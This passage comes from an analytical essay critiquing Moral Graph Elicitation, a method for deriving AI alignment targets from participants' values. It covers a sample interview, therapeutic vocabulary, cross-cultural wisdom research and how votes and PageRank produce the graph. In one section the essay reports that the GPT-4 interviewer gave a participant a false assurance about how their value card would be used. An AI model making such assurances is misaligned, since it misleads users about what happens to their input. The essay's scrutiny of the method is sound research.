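Everything the participant said about the baby is gone, and what remains is about the person making the decision. The MGE definition of a value did not require this. It excludes arguments for one political arrangement over another, and the participant had said nothing about what the state should forbid. A card could have directed ChatGPT's attention to the life that depends on the user's choice and cannot speak for itself. That would count as a constitutive attentional policy, and it would have shown other participants the real disagreement. So in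 this case the loss came more from how the chatbot conducted the interview than from the filter on political claims.

The card also leaves out the personal experience that the chatbot had pressed for. The participant had thought about making the same choice as the girl, and in hindsight saw that they had been scared and had thought mostly of themselves. A card about noticing when fear makes you forget other people might have appealed to both sides. Klingefjord and colleagues treat having considered an abortion as relevant expertise on this scenario, but this participant's card includes none of that expertise.

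In his 2024 talk, Klingefjord said that a card's title and description are generated and "not super important", because the attentional policies are what count. But this card's policies are hardly more specific than its title. Attending to "actions that align with the user's religious beliefs" doesn't specify which actions those are. Klingefjord and colleagues write that attentional policies are never nebulous or vapid, and they criticize a rival method for collecting principles as vague as "The AI should be fun." By that standard, this is a poor card. The participant also never used the words "loyalty" or "blessing". Those words may come from another person's interview, because the software shows participants an existing card when it classifies one as a match.

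### The promise about other users

The chatbot asked whether the card was accurate and what changes the participant would suggest. The participant answered "Yes exactly", as long as the user is a Christian. They explained that the Bible teaches that other religions are false, so encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow their faith would violate the participant's own.

The participant had clearly asked for an edit, and the chatbot could have made it by replacing "religious" with "Christian". Instead, it told the participant that the card "wouldn't be used to guide interactions with all users". It said ChatGPT would respect the participant's Christian beliefs and would respect other users' beliefs in the same way, which was what the participant had objected to. The participant said no, because they could not encourage anyone to follow a false God.

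The chatbot then said the purpose was to understand how the participant's values might guide ChatGPT's interactions "with you specifically". On that basis, it asked again whether the card was accurate. The participant answered, "Yes but only with fellow Christians." The chatbot thanked them for submitting their value, and the transcript ends without a revised card.

What the chatbot said about the card's use was untrue. MGE produces what Klingefjord and colleagues call an alignment target, a data structure that developers can turn into an objective for training a model. In its trial report, the Meaning Alignment Institute said it wanted one model that people all around the world could consider wise. To train such a model, developers would identify the moral context of a conversation, look up the highest-ranked card for that context, and rate possible replies by how well they follow it. It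 makes no difference who wrote the card. If "Religious Adherence" ranked highest for conversations about faith, the model would help Muslims adhere to Islam. (In the event another card, "Faith-anchored personal growth", won in that part of the graph, but it would cover a Muslim's faith just as well.)

The chatbot's first assurance could be read charitably to mean that no card guides every conversation, since cards apply only in certain contexts, but that reading does not fit its later statement about interactions with this participant specifically. The chatbot's closing message contradicts that later statement by saying that the participant's input will help the team understand how ChatGPT should respond to morally complex situations.

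GPT-4 may have improvised to get out of a standoff, and nothing suggests that the designers wanted to mislead anyone. But the participant accepted the card on a condition, and the moral graph cannot record that condition because a language model generates the contexts from the scenarios. Klingefjord and colleagues do not comment on the exchange, but they write that the process gathered this person's constitutive attentional policies and that the card is already "a substantial reduction in ideology".

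The exchange also shows how a card can make a value look shared when it isn't. A devout Muslim could approve "Religious Adherence" while thinking of Islam. The software would then record that person and this participant as having the same value, although each believes the other is adhering to something false. Klingefjord and colleagues say that a value has to be specific enough for sharing it to mean something. This participant saw the problem and raised it twice, but someone less stubborn might have approved the card anyway.

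By the end, the participant had picked up some of the chatbot's phrases about confidence and alignment, but their convictions had not changed, and they were as blunt about false religions as they had been about murder.

### Slogans from the left and the right

A table in the 2024 paper matches left-wing and right-wing abortion policies with the criteria that might lie behind them. It matches the left-wing policy, "Pro-choice," with encouraging the girl to make her own choice without imposing any other agenda, and with helping her find actions that affirm her autonomy. It matches the right-wing policy, "Follow the word of the religious leader," with helping her find people with more wisdom and life experience, and opportunities to see her life through the eyes of someone older.

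The left gives up much less in this table than the right does. Encouraging the girl to make her own choice is close to a definition of being pro-choice. The right-wing row starts from a rule about obeying religious leaders instead of the obvious counterpart, "pro-life", so the fetus is missing before the conversion begins. An atheist who opposes abortion would find none of their own views in it. A chatbot that followed all four criteria would suggest that the girl talk to someone older and wiser and then leave the decision to her, as many pro-choice counselors would.

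The imbalance may arise partly because "pro-choice" is a claim about how somebody should make a decision, which is also what attentional policies describe, while the pro-life position is about a third party. MGE's format can include a third party, but questions about a participant's own choices and feelings do not by themselves prompt participants to consider one. It is also unclear whether anyone moved from the opening statements to the criteria as the table shows. A note says that real users supplied the criteria, but not that the person who wanted wise elders had first told the girl to obey a religious leader.

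The Meaning Alignment Institute gave similar examples in its trial report, where it called "Every Life is Precious" and "My Body, My Choice" partisan lines. It suggested that "Her body, her choice" may reflect a value about acknowledging that people have to live with the decisions they have made. A pro-life campaigner could say the same thing as a warning. The advice to talk to a local religious leader may reflect a wish for the girl to have wise mentors. The report doesn't convert "Every Life is Precious", which already expresses something a person holds dear for its own sake and so doesn't seem to need converting.

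Edelman later explained "My Body, My Choice" differently on the Clearer Thinking podcast, in terms of what people know about their own lives. The two accounts are compatible, since people can repeat one slogan for different reasons, which is a large part of the case for interviewing them. But it makes the designers' examples weak evidence that the interview recovers what a person means, because they are guesses about what someone might mean.

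"Defund the Police" is a harder case. According to Klingefjord and colleagues, the chatbot would ask someone who offers this slogan about meaningful choices they have made, which would produce something more personal and relatable. None of the trial's scenarios was about policing, so they had no such interview to report. Some participants had faced a decision about abortion, but few people ever decide on a police budget. A supporter who thinks social workers should answer some emergency calls might end up talking about the time they calmed down an angry neighbor. The resulting card could be a sincere one about patience but wouldn't help decide who should answer the calls.

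By 2025 the designers' description of the religious answers had changed too. In the summary by Edelman and colleagues, people who began with the Bible ended up talking about trusted mentors and the girl's "personal relationship with faith and conscience". The participant in the published interview also began with the Bible, but never mentioned mentors or conscience. They did describe their faith as having matured, which fits part of the summary. But they wanted the Bible to tell the girl what to do, whereas a girl who consults her conscience may decide that abortion is permissible.

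The wording about a personal relationship with faith and conscience resembles the 2024 paper's description of "Faith-anchored personal growth", the card that others voted wiser than this participant's. Perhaps other religious participants did talk about conscience. Edelman and colleagues may also have attributed to religious participants a value that was ranked above their cards in the graph. They do not say how many people the summary covers.

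### White supremacy as a "bad value"

The Meaning Alignment Institute's design post gives two examples of what it called "bad values". A white supremacist's card might be about protecting their community, and "making the suckers pay" might become taking agency over one's situation. The institute wrote both examples before the trial to illustrate the method.

Losing the claim is a good thing here, since hardly anyone would want a chatbot that learned white supremacy from its users. But "Protecting my community" omits who belongs to the community and whom it needs protection from, which are the parts that make someone a white supremacist. If the person approves the card anyway, then people can approve a card that has lost their entire original position, and the designers can't rely on other participants' approval to show that their positions survived.

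MGE also treats white supremacy and opposition to abortion the same way, by looking for something relatable beneath each. But a decent system should refuse white supremacy, whereas millions of people oppose abortion after careful thought. MGE never requires anyone to argue which of these two kinds of view a claim expresses.

### Where the language of feelings and growth comes from

The 2024 paper omits the interviewer's prompt "for brevity" and refers readers to the project's code repository. None of the four questioning strategies the paper describes requires talk of feelings or personal growth. In an undated description of its tools, the Meaning Alignment Institute says the chatbot double-checks that it is not "incepting" values in people's minds or finding a value that merely sounds good.

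In the published interview, the chatbot introduced the subject of feelings and inferred a love of maturation from a change of opinion. Its last question before the card came closest to checking its interpretation, but it asked the participant to confirm two flattering statements, that the Bible made them more confident and more aligned with their values. Agreeing with those statements would rule out few other interpretations of what the participant valued.

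The language of growth also appears in material GPT-4 wrote for the voting stage. The two cards behind the astronomy story, "Inspiring Discipline" and "Igniting Curiosity", don't mention personal growth. But when GPT-4 had to state what both cards were really about, it wrote that the narrator had wanted to foster "a sense of achievement and personal growth", and the finished story praises curiosity for leading there. A parent who wants a ten-year-old to do his homework might instead think the child owes it to his teacher, or that children should do as they are told.

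Some cards direct attention outward rather than to the inner life. "Igniting Curiosity", for example, is about signs of interest in another person. But even "Epistemic Humility", which the paper uses to illustrate a scientific kind of honesty, includes the purpose someone feels on refining their beliefs. These examples show that the model sometimes supplies the therapeutic vocabulary, but not whether the prompt encourages this or GPT-4 does it on its own. The team could find out by running the same prompt on other language models. Nobody appears to have published a count of how often the interviewer raised feelings first, or how often growth appeared on a card when the participant had not mentioned it.

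### What the card may get right

Participants could edit their cards, and most later said the cards expressed what they care about. Even this participant began with "Yes exactly", and may have meant it. They argued from the commandment and said they gave up being pro-choice as their faith matured, which suggests that they oppose abortion because they believe God forbids it. If so, "Religious Adherence" is closer to their underlying reason than "murder" is, and an interviewer who had stopped at the first message would have missed that reason.

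The card might also lead to a reply that the participant would like. The girl in the scenario is a Christian, which meets the participant's condition. A model that followed the card would ask what her faith teaches, and in many churches the answer would be not to have an abortion. The problem arises when the card has to work for other people, which Klingefjord and colleagues require of a good alignment target. The card is about obeying one's own religion, whichever it is, but the participant cared about obeying the true God and said that the two were different.

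### An audit of lost claims

One interview cannot show how often any of this happened. The designers picked the one with the most ideological opening on abortion, so its card probably left out more than usual. Someone who opened by asking ChatGPT to be kind to the girl would have given the card less to leave out. But the designers offered this interview as an example of the process working, so it does show that they count a card as a success when it omits most of the opening claims and the participant has accepted it on a false assurance.

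Reading more interviews would resolve much of the uncertainty. The Meaning Alignment Institute said in 2023 that an outside group could audit how chats are turned into values. With 500 participants, such an audit would be manageable. Two coders, one who opposes abortion and one who supports access to it, could divide each opening message into separate claims before seeing the card or the participant's party. They would then mark whether the card still implies each claim, softens it, drops it or contradicts it. The main result would be the share of claims that the cards still imply, calculated separately for Republicans and Democrats.

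The coders should count verdicts separately from considerations. MGE participants are asked what ChatGPT should take into account, so it would not be surprising if the cards left out "Don't do it", but "the baby feels pain" is a consideration and should have a chance of being included. The coders should also trace each card's phrases to the participant, the chatbot or someone else's interview. The homework scenario would provide a comparison, since people's answers there are less likely to follow party lines.

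A high rate of loss would not prove the critics right, because people may drop a claim after realizing they care more about something else. Researchers could test this by showing participants their opening message beside their card and asking which missing claims they still want ChatGPT to consider. If Edelman and Klingefjord are right about slogans, most people will say the card already covers what they meant, whereas the critics would expect many to want the missing claims back, and opponents of abortion to want this more often than its defenders.

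## Who speaks the language of reflection and feeling

In the published interview, a participant argued from a commandment while the chatbot kept asking about feelings. How much that mismatch matters depends on who uses each kind of language. Therapeutic vocabulary is a fair common language for the cards if nearly everyone can use it to discuss right and wrong. But if it comes more naturally to some groups, such as professionals or liberal Christians, everyone else has to translate their views into it, and the translation may create some of the agreement between cards. Sociologists have argued since the 1960s about who talks this way, and psychologists have more recently compared what people in different countries call wise.

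### From creeds to therapies

In *The Triumph of the Therapeutic* (1966), the American sociologist Philip Rieff argued that the West was losing its shared commands. Earlier cultures, he thought, told people what they must not do and kept them well by committing them to a common purpose. In his view, "psychological man", who looks after his inner life and avoids commitments that don't benefit him, was now replacing the earlier religious and economic types. "Where creeds once were, there therapies will be," Rieff wrote, as quoted in VoegelinView's *Prophet of the Therapeutic*. If he was right, public figures could no longer ask for sacrifice in the name of a belief that everyone held.

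Rieff's evidence was his reading of Freud, Carl Jung, Wilhelm Reich and D. H. Lawrence. He also assumed that a society has only one culture at a time, and distrusted talk of subcultures, according to Salmagundi's *Philip Rieff's Fellow Teachers*. So his theory can't be used to compare how therapeutically Republicans and Democrats speak, or plumbers and psychologists. It even supports a partial defense of MGE. Rieff disliked therapeutic language, but if all Americans have become psychological men, they all share the language the chatbot uses.

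Loss (2002) objects in *Religion and the Therapeutic Ethos in Twentieth-Century American History* that Rieff's successors treated therapy as a replacement for religion, although 40 percent of Americans still reported going to church every week in 1998. Loss draws on a history by Eva Moskowitz, who traces therapeutic talk to New Thought, a self-help movement of the late nineteenth century. Its followers believed in a friendly God who wanted people to be happy, and blamed unhappiness on ignorance of him. Several of their books sold more than a million copies, all before Freud's American lectures of 1909. During the Second World War, army lectures on personal adjustment introduced millions of Americans to similar ideas.

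This history supports the designers, because many American Christians have talked about God in roughly the language of "Faith-anchored personal growth", the card that participants ranked above "Religious Adherence", for over a century. The language may sound like therapy, but they would not need a chatbot to teach it to them. However, New Thought began as a challenge to Protestants who considered the pursuit of personal pleasure in this life sacrilegious. A card in this vocabulary therefore favors one side of an old argument among Christians, and the participant in the published interview sounds more like those Protestants.

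### First and second languages

Robert Bellah and four colleagues interviewed some 200 white, middle-class Americans between 1979 and 1984 for *Habits of the Heart* (1985), as Spirituality & Practice reports. They worked partly in California, and some also worked in Boston, Philadelphia and a Southern city, but the reviewer at Religion Online notes that they found little regional difference. People's "first language" everywhere was individualism, and they explained their marriages, jobs and volunteering by what suited them or felt right. Many also had a second language, from the Bible or from the tradition of civic self-government, but used it less easily.

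Bellah's team thought this was bad for public life, because people who can justify a commitment only by what it does for them have trouble explaining what they owe to strangers. The interviewers pressed people on this. One asked a therapist whether she was responsible for other people, and kept asking until he got to her own children. She said she had a legal responsibility for them.

Both Bellah's team and MGE's designers believe that people's first answers hide something better. Edelman and Klingefjord think political slogans hide personal values, while Bellah and his colleagues thought personal talk hid commitments to a church, a town or a country, which people lived by but could no longer put into words. If Bellah's team was right, an interviewer who moves someone from "God forbids it" to "I feel more aligned" is leading them the wrong way, from the second language back to the first.

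Each team also found what its theory predicted, which is a reason to be suspicious of both. In the Intercollegiate Studies Institute's *Liberalism and the Loss of Community*, a conservative critic calls the fit between Bellah's interviews and his thesis too neat to believe entirely, though he grants that many Americans lack words for serious moral distinctions. The reviewer in the Claremont Review of Books found it hard to imagine much support for Ronald Reagan, who had recently won a landslide, among the four people the book presents as typical (a businessman, a small-town civic activist, a therapist and a left-wing organizer). The book is therefore poor evidence about how Republicans talk. According to The Christian Century, Bellah's team defended its focus on the white middle class by arguing that this group shapes the rest of society.

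One of Bellah's coauthors didn't think the country was deeply split. In *Under pressure*, a DW interview during a fight over the federal debt limit, he said that the extremes were polarized but about 80 percent of Americans didn't disagree with each other. This is close to Edelman's view, and it comes from a critic of therapeutic language. But it was an offhand estimate, and he blamed the polarization on money and organization on the far right, not on slogans.

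### Whose feelings count as competent

The sociologist Eva Illouz makes the most direct argument about class. In *Cold Intimacies*, Illouz (2007) argues that twentieth-century workplaces and families taught middle-class men and women to examine their emotions with much the same techniques. In her view, people have never performed their private selves so publicly, and she rejects the idea that they withdrew into private life. An MGE interview, which turns a memory of a pregnancy scare into guidance for an AI model, fits her description well. Reviewing Illouz's *Saving the Modern Soul* (2008), Woodstock (2009) lists its sources as historical documents, popular texts, visits to self-help workshops and interviews, including some with managers and business students, and warns that some readers will find the methods underexplained.

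Illouz told Ross, Sesma-Vazquez and Strong in *Therapy, Sociology, and the Modern Soul* that the middle class bought most psychological advice and then made it the norm for everyone. People who speak in another emotional style are penalized at school and at work. In the magazine *Guernica* (2010), she illustrated this with Ken Loach's film *Ladybird Ladybird*, as she remembered it. A poor mother loses her children after a fire at home and screams at the judge who rebukes her. The court takes the screaming as proof that she is an unfit mother, but Illouz thinks anyone would scream at such an injustice.

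"You would be committing murder" is also a kind of scream, and it does not appear on the card. This is consistent with Illouz's argument that psychologists harm political consciousness by teaching people to treat collective anger as a personal problem. Sanders and Young criticized deliberation for favoring calm, formal speakers. Illouz's criticism fits MGE more closely, because the style she describes welcomes feelings as long as the speaker stands back and examines them.

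Her account may exaggerate the class difference. Later interviews about heterosexual relationships found no class difference in how positively people viewed talking things over, although men and women still differed in how open they could be about their emotions. Nearly all participants in the MGE trial ended up with a card, so hardly anyone found the interview impossible. But people can get through an interview in a style that is not their own, especially when a language model writes up the result. The team balanced its sample by party but did not match it to the population by education, income or religion, so participants may still have been unusually comfortable with this kind of conversation.

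Psychologists have also found that people differ in what they treat as a moral matter. In *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?* (1993), Jonathan Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias told people in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities about offensive acts that hurt nobody, such as a family eating its dead pet. The answers depended more on class than on city. Poorer participants were much more likely to call these acts morally wrong, while richer ones tended to see them as a matter of custom or personal choice.

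Moral language also varies with politics. In *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Different Sets of Moral Foundations* (2009), Jesse Graham, Haidt and Brian Nosek found that American liberals rest their moral judgments mainly on harm and fairness, whereas conservatives also give considerable weight to loyalty, authority and purity. They also counted words in sermons and found that Southern Baptist preachers talked more about authority and purity, and Unitarian preachers more about harm and fairness. An interview that tends to recast authority and purity in other terms will therefore change more of what conservatives say than of what liberals say.

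### What people in other countries call wise

The moral graph depends on votes about wisdom, so it matters whether people mean similar things by the word. Rudnev, Barrett and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions of wisdom perception across twelve countries on five continents*, studied this with about 2,650 people between 2019 and 2021. Their 16 samples included Zulu speakers in South Africa and Meitei people in India. (The title counts twelve countries and the methods section eleven.)

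Each participant compared one person from a list of ten with the others on 19 characteristics. The list was: the participant, a scientist, a doctor, a teacher, a politician, a religious person, a fair person, and people aged 12, 45 and 75. For example, a participant might judge whether the doctor was more or less likely than the teacher to think logically, or to care for others' feelings, when facing a difficult choice with no clear right or wrong answer. Comparisons like these reduce the problem that people in some cultures pick higher numbers on any scale. Participants then rated how wise each person was.

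Rudnev and colleagues found that the answers fell into two groups. Reflective Orientation covers thinking logically and from several angles, thinking before acting, using experience, and controlling one's emotions. Socio-Emotional Awareness covers caring about other people's feelings, noticing one's own, and recognizing that one might be wrong.

| | Reflective Orientation | Socio-Emotional Awareness |
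|---|---|---|
| Correlation with wisdom ratings | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| Effect on wisdom ratings, holding the other dimension constant | 0.51 | −0.15 |
| Average correlation between regions in where they placed the ten people | 0.97 | 0.81 |

Reflective Orientation went with higher wisdom ratings in all eight regional groups of samples. Socio-Emotional Awareness went with higher ratings only for people whom participants saw as highly reflective. Among people they saw as less reflective, those who seemed more caring got lower wisdom ratings. For instance, participants saw the scientist and the teacher as about equally reflective and the teacher as more caring, but they rated the scientist wiser.

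These results support one part of MGE, because the idea that it is wise to stop and think about how you choose is not peculiarly Western. Participants also placed the 75-year-old high on both dimensions, so people in many countries would probably see a reply that sends the girl to someone older as wise.

The support does not extend to the therapeutic vocabulary. In this study, "reflective" means being logical and controlling one's emotions, and a person can do both without talking about feelings. One of Klingefjord and colleagues' example cards, "Embodied Authenticity", directs attention to bodily "sensations of openness or constriction" while speaking. Rudnev and colleagues included a very similar item, about noticing whether one's body tenses or relaxes when considering options, but dropped it from the main analysis because it added little. A second item on bodily awareness fitted the two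 dimensions differently across regions.

Even when people agree about reflection, they may partly be responding to status. Participants everywhere placed higher-status people, such as the doctor and the scientist, high on Reflective Orientation. Someone who would never talk like a doctor may still recognize when a card sounds like a doctor and vote for it. That vote would be sincere, but it is also what Illouz's account predicts, in which the middle class has made its own style the mark of competence.

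Participants also rated themselves as less reflective than six of the other nine people, but more socio-emotionally aware than six of them. Rudnev and colleagues suggest that people may value this awareness more, or that it is harder to check. Either way, because MGE starts by asking participants about their own good choices, it may bring out more talk of caring and feeling than they would use to describe somebody else's wisdom. The designers could test this by asking half of a sample about the wisest person they know, which is close to the chatbot's existing fallback question about role models.

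These were convenience samples, and those from the Americas were university students, so the high agreement between regions may not hold for whole populations. The characteristics also came mostly from existing psychological models of wisdom.

### Obedience as a personal path

Rudnev and colleagues describe an item about listening to nature or divinity and another about favoring one's own group, but none about obeying a parent, a scripture or a law. They acknowledge that asking about more specific behaviors, such as praying, might have revealed further dimensions. Moreover, they asked about choices with no clear right or wrong answer. Someone who believes that abortion is murder does not think the girl faces such a choice, and may think a wise person would see this. The study therefore can't show whether people count obedience as wisdom when they believe God has settled the matter.

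Klingefjord and colleagues' table matching abortion slogans with criteria gives the religious side an intermediate step, "Authority, Tradition", which they list as values in the ordinary sense. The table then moves to experienced people who can help the girl get perspective. But an authority is different from a source of perspective. A Catholic who accepts the Church's teaching on abortion, or a Muslim who asks a scholar for a ruling, wants to know what to do and intends to do it even if it is unwelcome. An older friend offers a perspective to weigh. Most believers would call it wise to listen to the friend, but many would still put the ruling first.

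The same thing happens when loyalty is redescribed as a wish for connection, or revealed truth as a faith journey. People can sincerely approve of the new description while still holding to the original.

A card could list "what my father has asked of me" or "whether scripture forbids it" and still fit MGE's definition of a value. The "Religious Adherence" card included some considerations like these, but participants favored a card about conscience and growth after reading GPT-4's transition stories. Converts often tell the opposite story, in which someone tires of consulting their own feelings and finds peace in keeping the commandments. If participants judged that person wiser too, the original votes would be better evidence about the storytelling than about religion.

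### Nigeria, China and the United Arab Emirates

Klingefjord and colleagues say they ran the trial only in the United States because of cost. They name Nigeria, China and the United Arab Emirates among the places that remain untested. In 2024 they were already working with a larger moral graph, but did not say where its participants lived.

Of the three countries, only China is in the wisdom study. The 225 Chinese participants, whose average age was under 23, also linked reflection with wisdom. But in an interview with Guernica, Illouz called therapy talk the shared language of professionals in Europe and the United States, and said it did not translate in Russia or China because it needs a certain idea of the individual. She offered no data, and her remark is now dated. In *Anxious China* (2020), the anthropologist Li Zhang draws on fieldwork in Kunming to describe a boom in counseling among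 the urban middle class. An interview about feelings might now work well with a Kunming office worker but badly with her grandparents, so class and age may matter as much as nationality.

Translation would also need care, because the English word "understanding" can mean grasping a fact or sympathizing with a person. Rudnev and colleagues used linguists, anthropologists and back-translation to handle such ambiguities. In MGE, a language model would write the cards and stories in each language, and any cultural slant it has could affect them.

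The countries in the wisdom study closest to the Emirates and Nigeria are Morocco and South Africa, respectively, but neither is a good substitute. Nigeria would be an especially hard test because its people are divided fairly evenly between Islam and Christianity. Muslims and Christians there could both vote for "Religious Adherence" while disagreeing about whether northern states should use Islamic criminal law, which Nigerians have fought over since 1999.

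## How the votes on wiser values were collected and counted

The edges of the moral graph come from participants' judgments of GPT-4's transition stories. Republicans and Democrats may have given the same answers because they recognized a real improvement, or because GPT-4 writes convincing stories. The published counts fit both explanations, but a fairly cheap experiment could distinguish between them.

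### How GPT-4 wrote the stories

Klingefjord and colleagues print the questions and answers behind the story in which "Inspiring Discipline" gives way to "Igniting Curiosity", for the context "When motivation is an issue":

1. What were both values really about? GPT-4 answered that the narrator had wanted to instill discipline in order to foster achievement and personal growth.
2. What did the move clarify about discipline? Curiosity can drive growth and achievement more powerfully than discipline alone.
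3. How did each attentional policy change? Curious people turned out to be inspiring examples too. Guiding people toward their passions replaced strategies for instilling discipline. Achievement felt more fulfilling when it came from curiosity.

Participants saw only the finished story about astronomy and the two cards.

The story therefore supports a conclusion that was already built into the questions. Asking what the move clarified presupposes that it clarified something. GPT-4's answer about what the values share matters just as much. A sense of achievement is the last of four items on the discipline card, but GPT-4 treated it as the whole purpose of discipline, so curiosity could appear wiser by providing more of it. If GPT-4 had instead described the purpose of discipline as doing your part when the work is dull, curiosity would have been a poor replacement.

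The story also doesn't match the scenario. The parent asked about a ten-year-old who won't do his homework, but the narrator seems to be an adult who is tired of routines and spends hours reading about the stars. The boy already spends hours absorbed in his computer. Someone could sincerely agree that the narrator became wiser and still think the boy needs a rule about screens.

Klingefjord and colleagues deliberately slanted the stories so that people would judge whether one value clarifies or balances another, rather than which one they like. They acknowledge that the method is exposed to model bias, which they call an "obvious drawback", and suggest that real changes of mind from participants' interviews might one day replace the ones GPT-4 invented.

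In the one published interview, the participant says they stopped being pro-choice as their faith matured. A story based on that account would move from personal choice toward obedience to God, but the votes in the religious part of the graph went roughly the other way.

### What counts as an edge

The 500 participants each read three stories, so the trial produced at most about 1,500 votes. The software picked stories close in theme to each participant's own card. The trial report and the later paper describe the counting differently.

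| | Meaning Alignment Institute, October 2023 | Klingefjord and colleagues, March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | Wiser, less wise, a parallel or unrelated concern, unsure | Yes, no, not sure |
| Rule for an edge | Most voters agree, no substantial minority favors the opposite direction, and answers vary little | A majority agrees |
| Size of the graph | 71 candidate edges with enough votes to consider | 100 edges among 85 cards |
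| Left out | 2 candidates, because voters disagreed about direction | Unresolved conflicts, "about 4% of the time", and the edges of one small cycle |

71 candidates cannot yield 100 edges, so the team must have collected more votes, lowered the threshold or counted differently in the meantime. Klingefjord and colleagues do not explain the change or say what the 4% is a percentage of.

Suppose four Democrats and three Republicans vote on a story, and all the Democrats say the narrator became wiser while all the Republicans say the narrator became less wise. A simple majority rule would create an edge, but the 2023 rule would reject it. The four answers used in 2023 are also more informative than yes or no, because a "no" could mean either that the narrator became less wise or that they took up a different concern.

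Neither account gives the number of votes behind each edge or states whether the software ever showed the same pair in the opposite order. The average number of votes per edge can't have been high. Even if every vote had gone to the 71 candidates, each would have received about 21 on average. Spread over 100 edges, the average would have been 15. The Meaning Alignment Institute put its code and an export of the graph in a public repository, where outside researchers could look for the missing figures.

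The graph also covers fewer than 3% of the possible comparisons, because 85 cards make 3,570 pairs and it has 100 edges. When two cards have no edge between them, people may have disagreed, thought the values equally wise, or never seen the pair. A reader would need the underlying votes to know which, even though a moral graph captures a community's "disagreements and trade offs" according to *Our Tech*, the Meaning Alignment Institute's undated description of its tools.

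### How much agreement a plausible story could produce

Imagine that participants share no view about which values are wiser, but say yes to any plausible story 70% of the time. (The 70% is made up, to show how the counting works.) If seven people vote independently, the chance that at least four say yes is

*P*(*X* ≥ 4) = Σ C(7, *k*) × 0.7^*k* × 0.3^(7−*k*), for *k* = 4 to 7, which is about 0.874.

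Across 71 candidates, a majority rule would then produce about 62 edges without any shared values. The result changes with the number of voters and the threshold:

| Votes per story | Yes votes required | Chance of an edge | Expected edges out of 71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 0.874 | 62 |
| 7 | 5 | 0.647 | 46 |
| 21 | 11 | 0.974 | 69 |

Collecting more votes makes the problem worse. Extra respondents usually make a poll more reliable because their random errors cancel out, but a persuasive story pushes every voter in the same direction. A stricter threshold helps, which is one reason to want to know which rule the team applied to the final graph.

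The Meaning Alignment Institute emphasizes that disagreement about direction eliminated only 2 of the 71 candidates. This is unsurprising if each pair appeared in only one order. A voter would then have to decide that a narrator who ends the story happier and more enthusiastic had become less wise in order to register the opposite direction. An unconvinced voter could more easily call the new value a parallel concern or say they were unsure. Few votes would therefore point the opposite way, whether or not people shared the underlying values.

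The tie between igniting curiosity and fostering a healthy family environment suggests that participants did not approve of everything. If they read stories about that pair that were written as persuasively as the others, and still declined to call either value wiser, they were exercising judgment. The tie would be stronger evidence if the number of votes were reported, since a pair that nobody saw would also have no edge between its values.

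### Running the stories backward

The experiment would use a second story for each pair, in which the narrator moves in the opposite direction. GPT-4 would answer the same questions with the cards swapped, and each participant would read one version, chosen at random.

A reversed story about discipline and curiosity is easy to imagine. The narrator has a dozen half-read books about astronomy and has never learned to use a telescope. They join a club that meets every Thursday, keep attending through the dull weeks, and one night find a faint galaxy on their own. They realize that they had wanted a sense of achievement from curiosity all along, and that discipline gave it to them.

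If participants vote for whichever value comes second, both stories should do well. If they really think curiosity is wiser, the reversed story should do badly. With seven votes on each version, the two explanations predict very different graphs:

| | Yes to the original story | Yes to the reversed story | Pairs out of 71 with a majority both ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| The story persuades people | 70% | 70% | About 54 |
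| People share a view of what is wiser | 70% | 20% | About 2 |

In the first case, most of the graph would be pairs where each card beats the other, and the designers' rules would delete them. The real result would probably fall somewhere between the two cases. If 70% accepted the original and 50% accepted the reversal, people would have some preference for curiosity, but much of the original majority would have come from the storytelling.

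The trial may already contain part of the answer, because the institute calls its two rejected edges "bidirectional". This could mean that participants saw all 71 pairs in both orders and only two won support both ways, which would be strong evidence of shared values and would mostly remove the worry about persuasive stories. It could also mean only that some voters picked "less wise" after a story told in one direction, which would be weak evidence. The vote records should settle which meaning is correct.

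GPT-4 might also write the reversed stories less well, either because the move is implausible or because its training biased it toward curiosity over discipline. To guard against this, the researchers could commission some stories from people who believe in each direction, and have separate readers rate the writing. They could also show another group of participants the two cards with no story. Splitting the results by party would be useful too, since Americans have long disagreed about whether children should above all obey or think for themselves.

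The Meaning Alignment Institute sets a similar condition for future AI. It hopes a superintelligent system could add edges for humans to double-check, but only if moral reasoning is hard to counterfeit, so that the system can't make arbitrary transitions sound good. GPT-4 should be held to the same standard for the 2023 trial. The institute says the trial showed that people can assess claimed gains in wisdom, even outside their own experience, but anyone who would also have accepted the reversed stories was not assessing much. The check will matter more if models do more of the work. The institute's *Research Applications* lists a "large-scale synthetic moral graph" as a funded project, and "synthetic" suggests that a model would supply some of what participants supplied in 2023.

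### Cycles and rankings

In their August 2023 design for the Meaning Alignment Institute, Edelman and Klingefjord treat a graph without cycles as a sign of agreement. They write that such a graph has a clear "wisdom gradient", so people roughly agree on which direction leads to wiser values even when they vote for different ones.

The trial's graph had only one cycle, but this is less impressive than it sounds because the graph has few places for cycles to form. Connecting its 85 cards into a single network takes 84 of its 100 edges, which leaves 16 to close loops. If the arrows pointed at random, a loop of three cards would form a cycle one time in four, and a loop of four cards one time in eight. Random voting would therefore probably produce only a few cycles. GPT-4's choices would make cycles even rarer if the software showed each pair in only one order. A model that consistently puts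 reflection after obedience would arrange the cards in a sequence, and voters who approved every story would preserve it.

To find the winning cards, the team used PageRank. In its usual form, the score *r* of card *v* is

*r*(*v*) = (1 − *d*)/*N* + *d* × Σ *r*(*u*)/*k*(*u*)

where *N* is the number of cards, *d* is typically 0.85, and the sum runs over every card *u* that voters judged less wise than *v*. Each such card divides its own score equally among the *k*(*u*) cards that beat it.

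Suppose voters judge card B wiser than three other cards, and card C wiser than B. If we count edges, B beats C by three to one. Under PageRank, if a card that never won scores 1, B scores 3.55 and C scores 4.02. C comes first because it inherits most of B's support. But if the edge from B to C is removed, C drops from first to joint last. So the top of the ranking can depend on one story that a handful of people read.

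Klingefjord and colleagues compare the method to hiring by referral, where you ask each person for the best person they know and follow the chain of referrals, rather than asking everyone in the world to vote for a candidate. In an example from the Meaning Alignment Institute's design post, Alice thinks Betty's value is wiser than her own, and Betty thinks Carla's is wiser than hers. Alice can then count as a supporter of Carla's value, since Betty "ought to know".

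This argument is reasonable if Betty is voting on her own value. In the trial, though, people voted on stories that resembled their card in theme, so those who put C above B may never have held B. Alice might also have liked Betty's value for something that Carla's leaves out. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge assuming that wisdom judgments carry over in this way, and say the assumption seems to hold for at least one step but needs more research.

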